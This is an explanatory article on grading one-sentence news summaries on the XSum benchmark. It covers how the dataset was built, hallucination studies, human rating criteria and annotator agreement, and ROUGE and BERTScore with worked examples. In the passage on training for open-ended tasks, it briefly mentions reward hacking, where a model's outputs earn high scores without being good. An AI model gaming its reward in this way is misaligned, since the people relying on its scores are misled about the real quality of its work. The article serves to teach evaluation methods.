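# Grading open-ended summaries on the XSum benchmark

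## What XSum asks for and why it is hard to grade

XSum, short for "extreme summarization", is a collection of BBC news articles that researchers use to test how well a computer program can summarize a text. The program is given an article and must produce one sentence answering the question "What is the article about?" *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the collection, along with a new model for the task. Most programs now tested on it are language models, which produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Their sentences are hard to grade because an article has many good one-sentence summaries and XSum supplies only one.

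### Building the dataset

A BBC news page opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. The page's HTML labels this sentence as the introduction, so a script can find and remove it. Narayan and colleagues did this for 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017, on subjects from politics and sport to weather and the arts. The remaining text is the source article, which a model has to summarise. The removed sentence is the reference summary, the dataset's only example of a good answer for that article, and a grader can compare the model's summary with it. They then randomly assigned 204,045 articles to training, 11,332 to validation (checking and adjusting a model during development) and 11,334 to the final test.

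The average source article is 431 words long and the average reference summary is 23, a little over 5% of the length. Each reference is the article's own opening sentence, so three people could assemble so many pairs without anyone writing new summaries. But the journalist wrote that sentence to introduce a story rather than to condense the paragraphs under it, so it sometimes contains information that the rest of the article does not support.

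An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the article, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new wording. Narayan and colleagues wanted a task on which copying would fail. They found that about 36% of the words in the test set's reference summaries don't appear in the source article, nor do about 83% of the word pairs (two words in a row) or 98% of the four-word runs. In two older datasets, from CNN and the Daily Mail, only 17% of the reference words and about 54% of the pairs are new. Copying the article's first remaining sentence therefore scores only 16.30 out of 100 on XSum under ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, whereas copying the first four sentences of a Daily Mail article scores 40.68.

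### One accident, several good sentences

The reference summary in the 2018 paper's example reads "A man and a child have been killed after a light aircraft made an ...". *What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019), a longer version of the paper, prints the whole source article. The article places the accident in Caparica, south-west of Lisbon, describes the dead as a middle-aged man and a young girl, and says the plane's two occupants were unharmed. It also includes several eyewitness accounts and other reports that the victims were sunbathing at the time. Its last line leaves the cause of the landing open.

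Six of the 21 words in the reference and 16 of its 20 word pairs are missing from that text. The missing words are "child", "have", "killed", "light", "aircraft" and "Portugal". The article uses "girl", "died" and "plane" instead, and a reader has to infer the country from Lisbon. Copying the article's first sentence would also be useless because it gives the location of "the incident" without describing it. BBC readers had just learned of the plane and the deaths from the sentence the researchers removed.

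Many other sentences would do as well as the BBC's. Three of them:

- Two people sunbathing near Lisbon died when a small plane came down on the sand.
- A light plane killed a middle-aged man and a young girl in an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach, but its two occupants were unharmed.
- It is still unclear why a small plane made the emergency landing that killed a man and a girl on a Portuguese beach.

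The sentence about sunbathing shares only the words "a" and "on" with the reference, but a reader would learn nearly the same thing from it. It leaves out that one of the dead was a child, which some people would consider a serious omission. The sentence with the two occupants has more detail than the reference, which a grader could treat as a merit or as clutter. The sentence about the cause shifts the emphasis away from the two deaths, mentioning them only in a subordinate clause. An editor might object to that, but nothing in the sentence is false, and the article does end on the cause.

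Working journalists differed in the same ways. A short item on the BBC's own news feed, *Plane kills two on Portuguese beach*, named Caparica and mentioned the landing before the deaths. Reuters, in *Two killed as plane lands on Portuguese beach* (2017), mentioned a "popular, crowded beach near Lisbon" and two deaths in its first sentence but did not describe the victims there. The Associated Press (2017) gave the victims' ages, 56 and 8, in its first sentence. Euronews, in *Two die after aircraft makes emergency landing on Portuguese beach* (2017), gave the ages as 30 and five. These outlets had their own information and were not summarising the BBC article, so their sentences are only a rough guide to what a model might write. The BBC article contains neither pair of ages, so a model that supplied either would be adding to its source, even if the ages were correct.

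People disagree about what belongs in a summary. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) asked annotators to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. Of the roughly 17 sentences in an average article, 5.4 were highlighted by at least one of the five annotators, but only 0.627 by three or more. When annotators were given three questions that the summary had to answer, the number highlighted by three or more rose to 1.392. So part of the disagreement comes from vague instructions, and XSum's are vague. Its one-sentence limit probably reduces disagreement, since it leaves room for little besides the main event. Every version of the beach story above, for example, mentions the plane and the deaths.

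Human summaries of the same text differ in wording as well as content. *References Matter* (2025) used three datasets with several human summaries per text and scored each summary against the others with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The averages were 28.52, 27.46 and 24.88 out of 100. The lowest came from DUC2004, a news dataset whose summaries have at most 75 characters. A low ROUGE-L score therefore does not by itself show that a summary is bad. XSum has only one reference per article, so the same check would require somebody to write more summaries.

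### No answer key

A sum such as 17 + 26 has one answer, and a multiple-choice question has one correct letter. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, graded 31 models on sets of school mathematics and general-knowledge questions in the standard way:

accuracy = (problems where the model's answer equals the key) ÷ (all problems)

Finding the answer in the model's output is fiddly. Comparing it with the key is then mechanical, so two graders with the same key will get the same total.

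Under that rule, all three new beach sentences would score zero because none is identical to the reference. If the rule required only similarity, a false summary could score well. Changing "Portugal" to "Spain" in the reference makes the summary false, but 20 of the 21 words still match.

Many other tasks people give language models share this difficulty. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of open-ended tasks that have no automatic check of overall quality, several requirements to meet at once and more than one valid response. The paper studies video script writing, but XSum also fits the description. The lack of an automatic check matters for training too, because reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with large gains in mathematics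 and code, where a program can verify the result. It points out that for open-ended work, human annotation is expensive, and a model trained to predict human ratings is open to reward hacking, in which outputs earn high scores without being good.

Without an answer key, researchers can use three kinds of automatic grader. A reference-based grader scores a summary by its similarity to the reference summary. A source-based grader instead checks whether the source article supports the summary. A judge model is a general language model prompted to score a summary or choose between two.

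*SAUCE* (2026) groups source-based graders and judge models as "reference-free", a common label, though some researchers do show the judge model a reference. The reference-based family is the oldest and still the most popular. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from recent language-technology conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore, a similarity measure that credits paraphrase, in 44%. Researchers test all three families against the ratings of human readers, who are slow and costly and do not always agree with each other.

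### Small models, large models and how people prompt them

A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million parameters (125M) to 175 billion (175B).

A model's size largely determines the hardware it needs. In a common format each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters of a 70B model alone fill 140 gigabytes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, say that one such model needs two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with fewer than 4B parameters needs under 8 gigabytes and can run on a personal computer or a phone. There is no agreed definition of a small model. Xu and colleagues count models with fewer than 4B parameters as small,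 while Hakim counts anything up to 10B.

Small models are of practical interest because they can summarise the news on a phone, which is cheap and avoids sending the user's reading to somebody else's server. If a small model's sentences are about as good as a large one's, there is little reason to pay for the large one. News summaries are a plausible place to look for such a result, since the facts are all in the article and the model does not have to store them in its parameters. A grader has to establish whether the small model's sentences are about as good.

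Models differ in their training as well as their size. After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, even if that text is a request to summarise. Instruction tuning trains the model further on many tasks phrased as requests, so that it learns to carry them out. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) give an example from the 175B GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Given an article about an expensive handbag, it produced a summary with a factual error and then added an unrequested question about the article's main idea.

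The form of the prompt matters too. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction but no examples. For XSum, Zhang and colleagues gave the model an article and then asked for a one-sentence summary. In few-shot prompting, the model first sees some worked examples, which in that study were five articles with their summaries. These examples don't change the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, which is further training on one task, typically with thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues remark that zero-shot prompting can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not be able to tell what format the questioner wants. On XSum, the instruction specifies the length but not which details the BBC would have chosen. A few examples from the dataset give the model some idea of the BBC's habits, so a few-shot model has an advantage with any grader that rewards similarity to the BBC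 sentence.

The evidence on model size is mixed, and the studies used different graders. Zhang and colleagues used human raters and found that instruction tuning mattered more than size, since a 350M model with instruction tuning could match the 175B GPT-3 without it. Xu and colleagues compared summaries with references written by large models and reported that the best models under 4B came close to 70B ones. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) tested a fine-tuned 3B model on one-sentence summaries of scientific papers and concluded that models trained specifically for the task still beat general-purpose ones. That study scored similarity to reference summaries, so the result may partly reflect the choice of grader, because specialized training teaches a model the style of the references.

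Small models can also outscore large ones on tasks that have an answer key. Hakim found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models of up to 10B parameters beat much larger ones, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The size of that gap means little by itself, because Hakim selected the problems for having one. But when the models were told to keep their answers short, the large ones gained 26 points on these problems and overtook the small ones on the grade-school mathematics among them. The answer key stayed the same, so the change in ranking must have come from how the models responded to the prompt. With XSum, a researcher who sees a small model overtake a large one has to ask whether the grader caused the change.

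## Decide what counts as a correct summary

Calling a summary wrong can mean that it fails on any of four qualities, which researchers grade separately: faithfulness (whether the article supports it), factuality (whether it is true), relevance (whether it captures the point of the story) and coherence (whether it reads well). A summary can fail on one and pass on the others, so a model's score depends on which one the grader measures.

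### Four questions for a rater

A summary is faithful if the source article supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true, whether or not it appears in the article. A summary of the beach accident that added the Associated Press's ages for the victims would be unfaithful to the BBC article, but still factual if the agency had the ages right. A summary that repeats a mistake from the article is faithful but not factual.

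Researchers call unsupported content a hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which distort something in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add something to it. In their example, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model described Sadiq Khan, his likely Labour rival, as a "former London mayor". This is intrinsic because the name and the office both come from the article, but the model connected them wrongly. Another model changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which is extrinsic because that name appears nowhere in the article. A paraphrase is not a hallucination, and neither is anything a reader can infer from the article.

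Relevance is whether the summary picks out the article's main points, and coherence is whether it reads as clear, connected text. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defined both, and later studies have reused its definitions. Its raters scored each from 1 to 5, along with fluency (the grammar of individual sentences) and "consistency", its term for faithfulness. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) judges relevance by whether the summary contains "all and only the important aspects" of the article. By that standard, a summary of the beach article could lose marks for omitting the child or for mentioning the plane's unharmed occupants.

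| Criterion | Question for the rater | What the rater needs to read | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the article support everything in the summary? | The article | Yes or no, 1 to 5, or marks on the unsupported words |
| Factuality | Is everything in the summary true? | The article and outside sources | Yes or no |
| Relevance | Does the summary contain the important points and nothing else? | The article | 1 to 5 |
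| Coherence | Does the summary read as clear, connected text? | The summary | 1 to 5 |

Fabbri and colleagues' coherence criterion doesn't fit XSum well, because it is meant for longer summaries that "build from sentence to sentence", and an XSum summary has only one sentence. Raters can still check whether that sentence is coherent on its own. Maynez and colleagues showed three annotators each summary without its article and asked them to mark any words that made it incoherent. All three marked the same word in 0.8% of the BBC's summaries and in 9.5% to 20.3% of the summaries from the four models tested.

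### Counting hallucinations on XSum

That coherence check was a side task in the study that defined the hallucination problem on XSum. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, one from each model and the reference summary. The models were:

- PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article
- TConvS2S, the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues had introduced together with the dataset
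- TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained on XSum from scratch
- BERTS2S, a similar Transformer that started from the parameters of BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of general text

They had also fine-tuned a GPT model, but dropped it from the human study because its ROUGE and BERTScore results were poor.

The annotators were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies. Three of them read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article, marked every stretch of words that the article did not support, and labelled each stretch intrinsic or extrinsic. They had strict instructions to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

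In a second task, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. A summary that contradicted its article counted as false, and a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators judged it true. Maynez and colleagues left the references out of this task because they presumed them to be factual.

The table gives the results as percentages of the 500 summaries from each source. Some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination, so the first two rows add up to more than the third.

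| Share of summaries (%) | PTGEN | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BERTS2S | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | 19.9 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 63.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Either kind | 75.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Faithful | 24.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Faithful or factual | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 34.7 | not tested |

More than 70% of the summaries from every source contained a hallucination, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that can be true, but across the four models, only about 6% of the summaries with one counted as factual. The paper bases its statement that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong on this figure. BERTS2S did best, at about 10%. Maynez and colleagues credit its earlier training on general text, which gave it some background knowledge.

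The share of individual additions that were false could be well below 90%, because the annotators judged whole sentences. The discarded GPT model, for example, correctly added 2016 as the year of the London election but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" in the same sentence. Under this rule, a true addition gets no credit if it appears with a false one, and a single doubtful annotator is enough to fail a summary.

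The rule for counting hallucinations was lenient by comparison. Under it, an average of about 77% of the four models' summaries contained hallucinations, yet 1,869 of their 2,000 summaries (93%) went on to the truth check, presumably because one annotator's mark was enough to send a summary there. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, the published data list each annotator's marks separately, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

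The annotators agreed fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the marks on individual words and between 0.88 and 0.91 for the true-or-false judgements.

### Why the BBC's sentences fail the test

The references did no better on faithfulness than the models' summaries, although professional journalists wrote them. Journalists often give a person's full name and job, or the place and year of an event, in the opening sentence and don't repeat them later. XSum removes that sentence from the source article and uses it as the reference, so some of its facts are missing from what remains. In the Goldsmith example, the reference gives the year of the election, but the rest of the article does not.

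The intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4% of references can also be harmless. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined two things from the article in a way the article alone doesn't justify, though readers know it is right.

Models trained on XSum learn to supply names and dates that aren't in the article, because training rewards them for reproducing such details from the reference summaries. Even a few examples in the prompt have an effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned 175B GPT-3 scored 0.97 out of 1 for faithfulness on XSum with only an instruction, and 0.77 when the prompt also contained five articles with their reference summaries.

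### Should a true addition count as an error?

Under a strict faithfulness rule, "President Obama" and "Nigel Goldsmith" are the same kind of failure. Many researchers find that unreasonable, including Maynez and colleagues, who counted the hallucinations. They argued that hallucinations are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factual given the article and relevant background knowledge. People who summarise in their own words naturally draw on what they know, they reasoned, and a writer's understanding of the game improves a sports report. They also acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus on this.

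Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, supported this point with a more detailed count. They took 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, a stronger model than the four above, and labelled each named entity, such as a person, place, date or number. Of 2,838 entities, 67.69% had support in the article, 15.54% were true additions, 14.83% were additions that were false or impossible to verify, and 1.94% were intrinsic hallucinations. In one summary, BART expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't know him.

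About half of BART's added entities were true, compared with 6% of summaries in the earlier study. BART was the better model, but counting entities instead of whole summaries must also explain part of the gap, since a correct first name now counted as true even if the rest of the sentence was wrong.

The same count also supports strict grading. If an added name or date is right only half the time, readers have to look it up before relying on it, and most people read a summary to avoid that work. A grader that accepts true additions has to look them up too, which makes every judgement slower and dependent on what a search finds. A model that adds facts from memory is also doing something its user may not have asked for. For instance, the XSum prompt that Zhang and colleagues used left open whether the model could use background knowledge.

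The strict rule is hard to apply because nobody has settled how much a rater may infer. For example, a rater could treat "Portugal" in the beach reference as an inference from the article's "Lisbon" or as an addition to it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a harder case, a golf article in which Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket. A model wrote that he had won the Masters six times. A golf fan would call that a paraphrase, but a rater who doesn't know that Masters champions receive a green jacket would find no support for it in the article.

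Ding and colleagues gave a separate label, "Out-Dependent", to content that follows from the article only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page to use this label. An earlier dataset, FaithBench, had labelled doubtful cases "benign" or "questionable", but Ding and colleagues thought these labels too vague and found cases that FaithBench's annotators had mislabelled.

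They then labelled 2,044 sentences from several models' summaries of articles from a mix of datasets. On average, about 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, about 6% were unfaithful and another 16% fell into the doubtful categories. Across all models, nearly all the sentences in those categories were Out-Dependent. A strict grader would therefore fail about 22% of GPT-5's sentences and a lenient one about 6%. Both figures are far below the 2020 rates, but the two studies used different articles and counted different things, so the drop is hard to measure exactly.

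The choice can also reverse a ranking. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It used automatic methods that split each summary into claims and calculate the share that the evidence supports. One of its datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with news reports for general readers. When the only permitted evidence was the research paper, the human reports scored 0.689 and the models scored from 0.724 to 0.752. When the methods could also search the web, the human reports scored higher than the models' summaries, because the journalists had added accurate background that was counted as unsupported when only the research paper was allowed as evidence.

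Liu and colleagues did not test XSum, but its references contain additions of the same sort, so a similar reversal is plausible there. On their other four datasets, however, human summaries scored higher than model summaries even when the source was the only evidence. Strict checking puts human writers at a disadvantage when they add a lot of background, as science reporters must.

### Asking raters for scores

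Marking unsupported words takes time and trained annotators. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler design and covered many more models. They sampled 100 articles from XSum's validation set (and another 100 from CNN/Daily Mail) and recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three raters judged each summary, giving a yes or no for faithfulness and a score from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance, following Fabbri and colleagues' definitions. Zhang and colleagues left out fluency because the language models' sentences were mostly fluent.

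A model's faithfulness score in this design is the share of "yes" votes. The XSum references scored 0.37, so raters judged the whole sentence supported a little over a third of the time. Of the 17 model set-ups tested on XSum, only one scored lower. The references scored 4.13 for coherence but 3.00, the middle of the scale, for relevance. The low relevance score is more surprising than the low faithfulness score, since the BBC journalist presumably knew what the story was about. Perhaps raters who saw unfamiliar facts in a summary gave it lower scores for both.

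The 0.37 is higher than the 23.1% of references that annotators judged faithful in the 2020 study. The articles were different, but the annotators' task probably matters too. An annotator who has to mark every unsupported phrase is likely to notice more of them than one who reads the sentence and gives a single verdict.

Untrained raters may also fail to keep the criteria separate. Fabbri and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts score the same model summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and found almost no correlation between the two groups' scores. The workers tended to give similar scores on all four scales, as if an overall impression had influenced each one. For example, one summary was accurate but badly garbled, and contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the workers gave it 3.2 and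 2.8. Zhang and colleagues also recruited their raters on Mechanical Turk and used the same definitions, so small differences between their coherence and relevance scores should be treated with some caution.

### When raters disagree

Annotators wouldn't have to keep scales apart if they were only asked which summary they prefer. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a second study, with 100 pairs of summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles. Each pair had one summary by a freelance writer and one by the instruction-tuned 175B GPT-3, both around 50 words long. Six annotators judged every pair without knowing which was which, and could choose either summary or call the two equally good.

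Overall, the annotators liked the two sources equally. But they hardly agreed on which summary was better in a given pair. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. The alpha for overall preference was 0.07, so the annotators disagreed 93% as often as chance would predict. For example, if two annotators each chose the human summary half the time and never declared a tie, they would disagree on 50 of 100 pairs by chance and on about 46 or 47 with an alpha of 0.07.

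The six annotators seem to have wanted different things from a summary. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because they had passed a qualification round and each had a fairly stable preference for either the writers' summaries or the model's. One annotator had also worked as a writer in the study. That person paraphrased heavily but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied much more from the article. An even split in the total can therefore come from people with opposite tastes, and a different six people could have clearly preferred one source.

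Asking the annotators the narrower question of which summary contained more facts raised alpha to 0.32, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate. Discussion and review help more. The three experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study began with an alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. They reached 0.71 after seeing each other's scores and reviewing the summaries on which they differed widely. Some of that increase may have come from experts deferring to their colleagues. Afterwards, they disagreed most on relevance and coherence.

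### Choosing what to grade

For most purposes, faithfulness is the best criterion to start with on XSum. Raters can check it against the article without a web search, trained annotators agree reasonably well, and invented facts are the hardest fault for readers of the summary to spot. The instructions should include a rule for background knowledge, with examples such as Lisbon and Portugal. Better still, raters can sort summaries into three groups: supported by the article, unsupported but true, and unsupported and false or unverifiable. Anyone can calculate both the strict and the lenient score from these ratings.

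Faithfulness cannot be the only criterion, because a model can satisfy it by copying. A copy of the beach article's first remaining sentence would be faithful but useless as a summary. Relevance therefore needs its own rating, even though people agree on it less. Coherence matters least here, since current models rarely garble a one-sentence summary.

Liu and colleagues object to asking for one overall judgement because it mixes fluency with content. Adding these ratings together has the same problem. Their raters scored human summaries above the models' for faithfulness and informativeness (how much of the important content a summary covers), but below GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's for coherence. The overall ranking still favoured the human summaries, but mixing fluency with content can change the winner when the competitors are closer.

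Two models from Zhang and colleagues' XSum ratings show how. BRIO, a model fine-tuned for summarisation, scored 0.58 for faithfulness, 4.68 for coherence and 3.89 for relevance. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 model called Ada, working without examples, scored 0.81, 3.90 and 3.87. To put all three ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, subtract 1 from the coherence and relevance scores and divide by 4. The weighted averages are then:

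| Weighting | BRIO | Instruction-tuned Ada |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Coherence counts double | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness counts double | 0.70 | 0.77 |

With equal weights the two models look equally good, and other defensible weightings can put either one ahead. The separate ratings are more informative. BRIO wrote smoother sentences and the two models were level on relevance, but raters found unsupported content in BRIO's summaries about twice as often, in 42% of their votes compared with 19% for the other model.

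## Score the summary against the reference sentence

Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of a 2003 summarisation contest would need more than 3,000 hours of work. Researchers who adjust a model every day can't wait for that, so they usually use a program to compare the model's sentence with the BBC's. Lin's program, also called ROUGE, counts the words the two sentences share.

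### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The general term for a run of n words is an n-gram. After converting both sentences to lower case and dropping the punctuation, the software calculates:

precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the model's summary

recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

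A summary with high precision contains little that is missing from the reference, and one with high recall covers most of the reference. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It equals twice the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number in the two sentences. If a word appears twice in the summary but only once in the reference, it counts as one match. Papers usually report the average F1 over all the test articles, multiplied by 100.

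Lin's original ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 used recall alone. Adding words to a summary can raise its recall but never lower it. XSum papers generally report F1, and "ROUGE" means F1 below unless stated otherwise.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both sentences in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that list divided by the number of words in the summary, and recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. Lin explained the purpose with the reference "police killed the gunman". Both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share one word pair with it, "the gunman", so they have the same ROUGE-2 score although they mean opposite things. ROUGE-L gives the first 75 and the second 50, because the first has three words in the same order as the reference and the second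 has only two.

### Three summaries of the Goldsmith article

The article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination is a good test because Maynez and colleagues printed five models' summaries of it with their ROUGE scores. The reference, which is the opening sentence of BBC News' *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, reads "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ..." It has 16 words and 15 pairs of adjacent words.

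BERTS2S, the model that started from BERT's parameters, wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." This is correct. Its scores work out as follows:

- ROUGE-1: nine of its 11 words are in the reference, all except "chosen" and "to". Precision is 9/11, recall is 9/16, and F1 is 18/27, or 66.7.
- ROUGE-2: five of its ten word pairs match ("Zac Goldsmith", "has been", "contest the", "London mayoral" and "mayoral election"). F1 is 10/25, or 40.0.
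- ROUGE-L: the longest common subsequence is "Zac Goldsmith contest the London mayoral election", with seven words. "Has been" drops out because the BBC put it at the end. F1 is 14/27, or 51.9.

PTGEN, the recurrent network, generated a summary that said "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" and ended with the baffling phrase "to elect a new Conservative MP". The first name, the party and the result are all wrong, yet eight of the summary's 19 words count as matches. Five are identical to words in the reference: "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the" and "London". The other three match because the software first removes word endings, a step called stemming, so "mayor" matches "mayoral", "elected" matches "election", and "Conservative" matches "Conservatives". The match on "elected" raises the score even though that word makes the claim false.

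For comparison, here is a true summary written for this example: "The Tories have picked the MP for Richmond Park to run for mayor of the capital." It doesn't name Goldsmith, but a British reader would learn the same news from it. Only four of its 16 words match the reference, and three of those are function words ("the" twice and "for" once).

| Summary | Words | Shared words | Shared pairs | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
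|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S (correct) | 11 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| PTGEN (false) | 19 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| Constructed paraphrase (correct) | 16 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The scores for the two models' summaries match the published ones to the last digit. All three versions of ROUGE score the false summary higher than the true paraphrase. The other three models' summaries of this article also contain errors and would also outscore the paraphrase, with ROUGE-1 scores from 35.3 to 50.0.

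The gap is even wider for the beach accident, where the false version set in Spain has a ROUGE-1 score of 95.2 and the sentence about two people sunbathing near Lisbon has a score of 11.1.

One unlucky sentence has little effect on a model's average score over thousands of articles. But a model that regularly writes "Tories" where the BBC writes "Conservatives" loses points throughout the test set, and adding more articles won't correct for that.

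### Giving credit for paraphrase

BERTScore tries to fix this by comparing meanings. A language model such as BERT turns every word of both sentences into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and on the words around it. (Strictly, it does this for word pieces, since BERT splits rare words.) Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures this:

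cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and |a| is the length of the vector. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a reference x with k words and a summary y with m words, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define:

recall = (1/k) × Σ over words xᵢ in the reference of maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

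precision = (1/m) × Σ over words yⱼ in the summary of maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The program matches each word in the summary and the reference with the most similar word in the other sentence, then averages the similarities for each sentence. F1 combines the two averages as before.

In this example, the reference is "Conservatives chose Goldsmith", the summary is "Tories picked Goldsmith yesterday", and the similarities are invented. They are 0.80 for "Conservatives" and "Tories", 0.85 for "chose" and "picked", and 0.95 for the two uses of "Goldsmith", whose vectors differ slightly because the surrounding words differ. Recall is (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.87. "Yesterday" has no good counterpart in the reference, and its best similarity is 0.40. Precision is therefore (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.80. The two sentences share only one word, so ROUGE-1 is 2/7, or 28.6 out of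 100.

In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". ROUGE-1, which counts matching words, gives "people like visiting places abroad" a score of 44.4 and "consumers prefer imported cars" only 25.0, although only the second means the same as the reference. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also offer an option that gives rare words more weight than common ones such as "the" and "for".

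Raw BERTScores tend to bunch together in a narrow range, since even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. The paper therefore suggests a rescaled version. It pairs up random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and model, and takes their average score b as the new zero:

rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling never changes which of two models scores higher, but comparing a raw score from one paper with a rescaled score from another is badly misleading.

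BERTScore would probably treat the Tory paraphrase better than ROUGE does. It is less clear that it would punish "Nigel" for "Zac", because two men's first names before the same surname are used in very similar ways. In practice the two measures often agree. On Maynez and colleagues' 500 articles, BERTScore put all five models in the same order as ROUGE-1:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
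|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 38.42 | 16.96 | 31.27 | 78.85 |
| TranS2S | 32.28 | 11.66 | 24.65 | 75.69 |
| TConvS2S | 30.89 | 11.47 | 25.80 | 75.23 |
| PTGEN | 30.01 | 9.38 | 23.76 | 74.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 21.82 | 4.72 | 16.28 | 70.35 |

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) introduced a metric of the same name, which uses a BERT model to predict how a person would rate a sentence against its reference. The model was trained first on millions of artificially altered Wikipedia sentences and then on a few thousand human ratings. Those ratings came mainly from machine translation, where a good output should say everything the reference says, an assumption that suits XSum less well.

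### What a high score looks like on XSum

To judge a ROUGE-1 score of 30, which sounds poor, one needs to know what a program could score without summarising. Narayan and colleagues calculated this in two ways. The first was to copy the opening of the article (on XSum, its first remaining sentence). The second was to copy whichever sentence in the article had the highest ROUGE score against the reference. No real system could use the second method, since it requires the reference, but it gives the upper limit for any program that only copies a single sentence.

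| Dataset | Copy the opening (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) | Best possible copying (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 16.30 / 1.61 / 11.95 | 29.79 / 8.81 / 22.65 |
| CNN | 29.15 / 11.13 / 25.95 | 50.38 / 28.55 / 46.58 |
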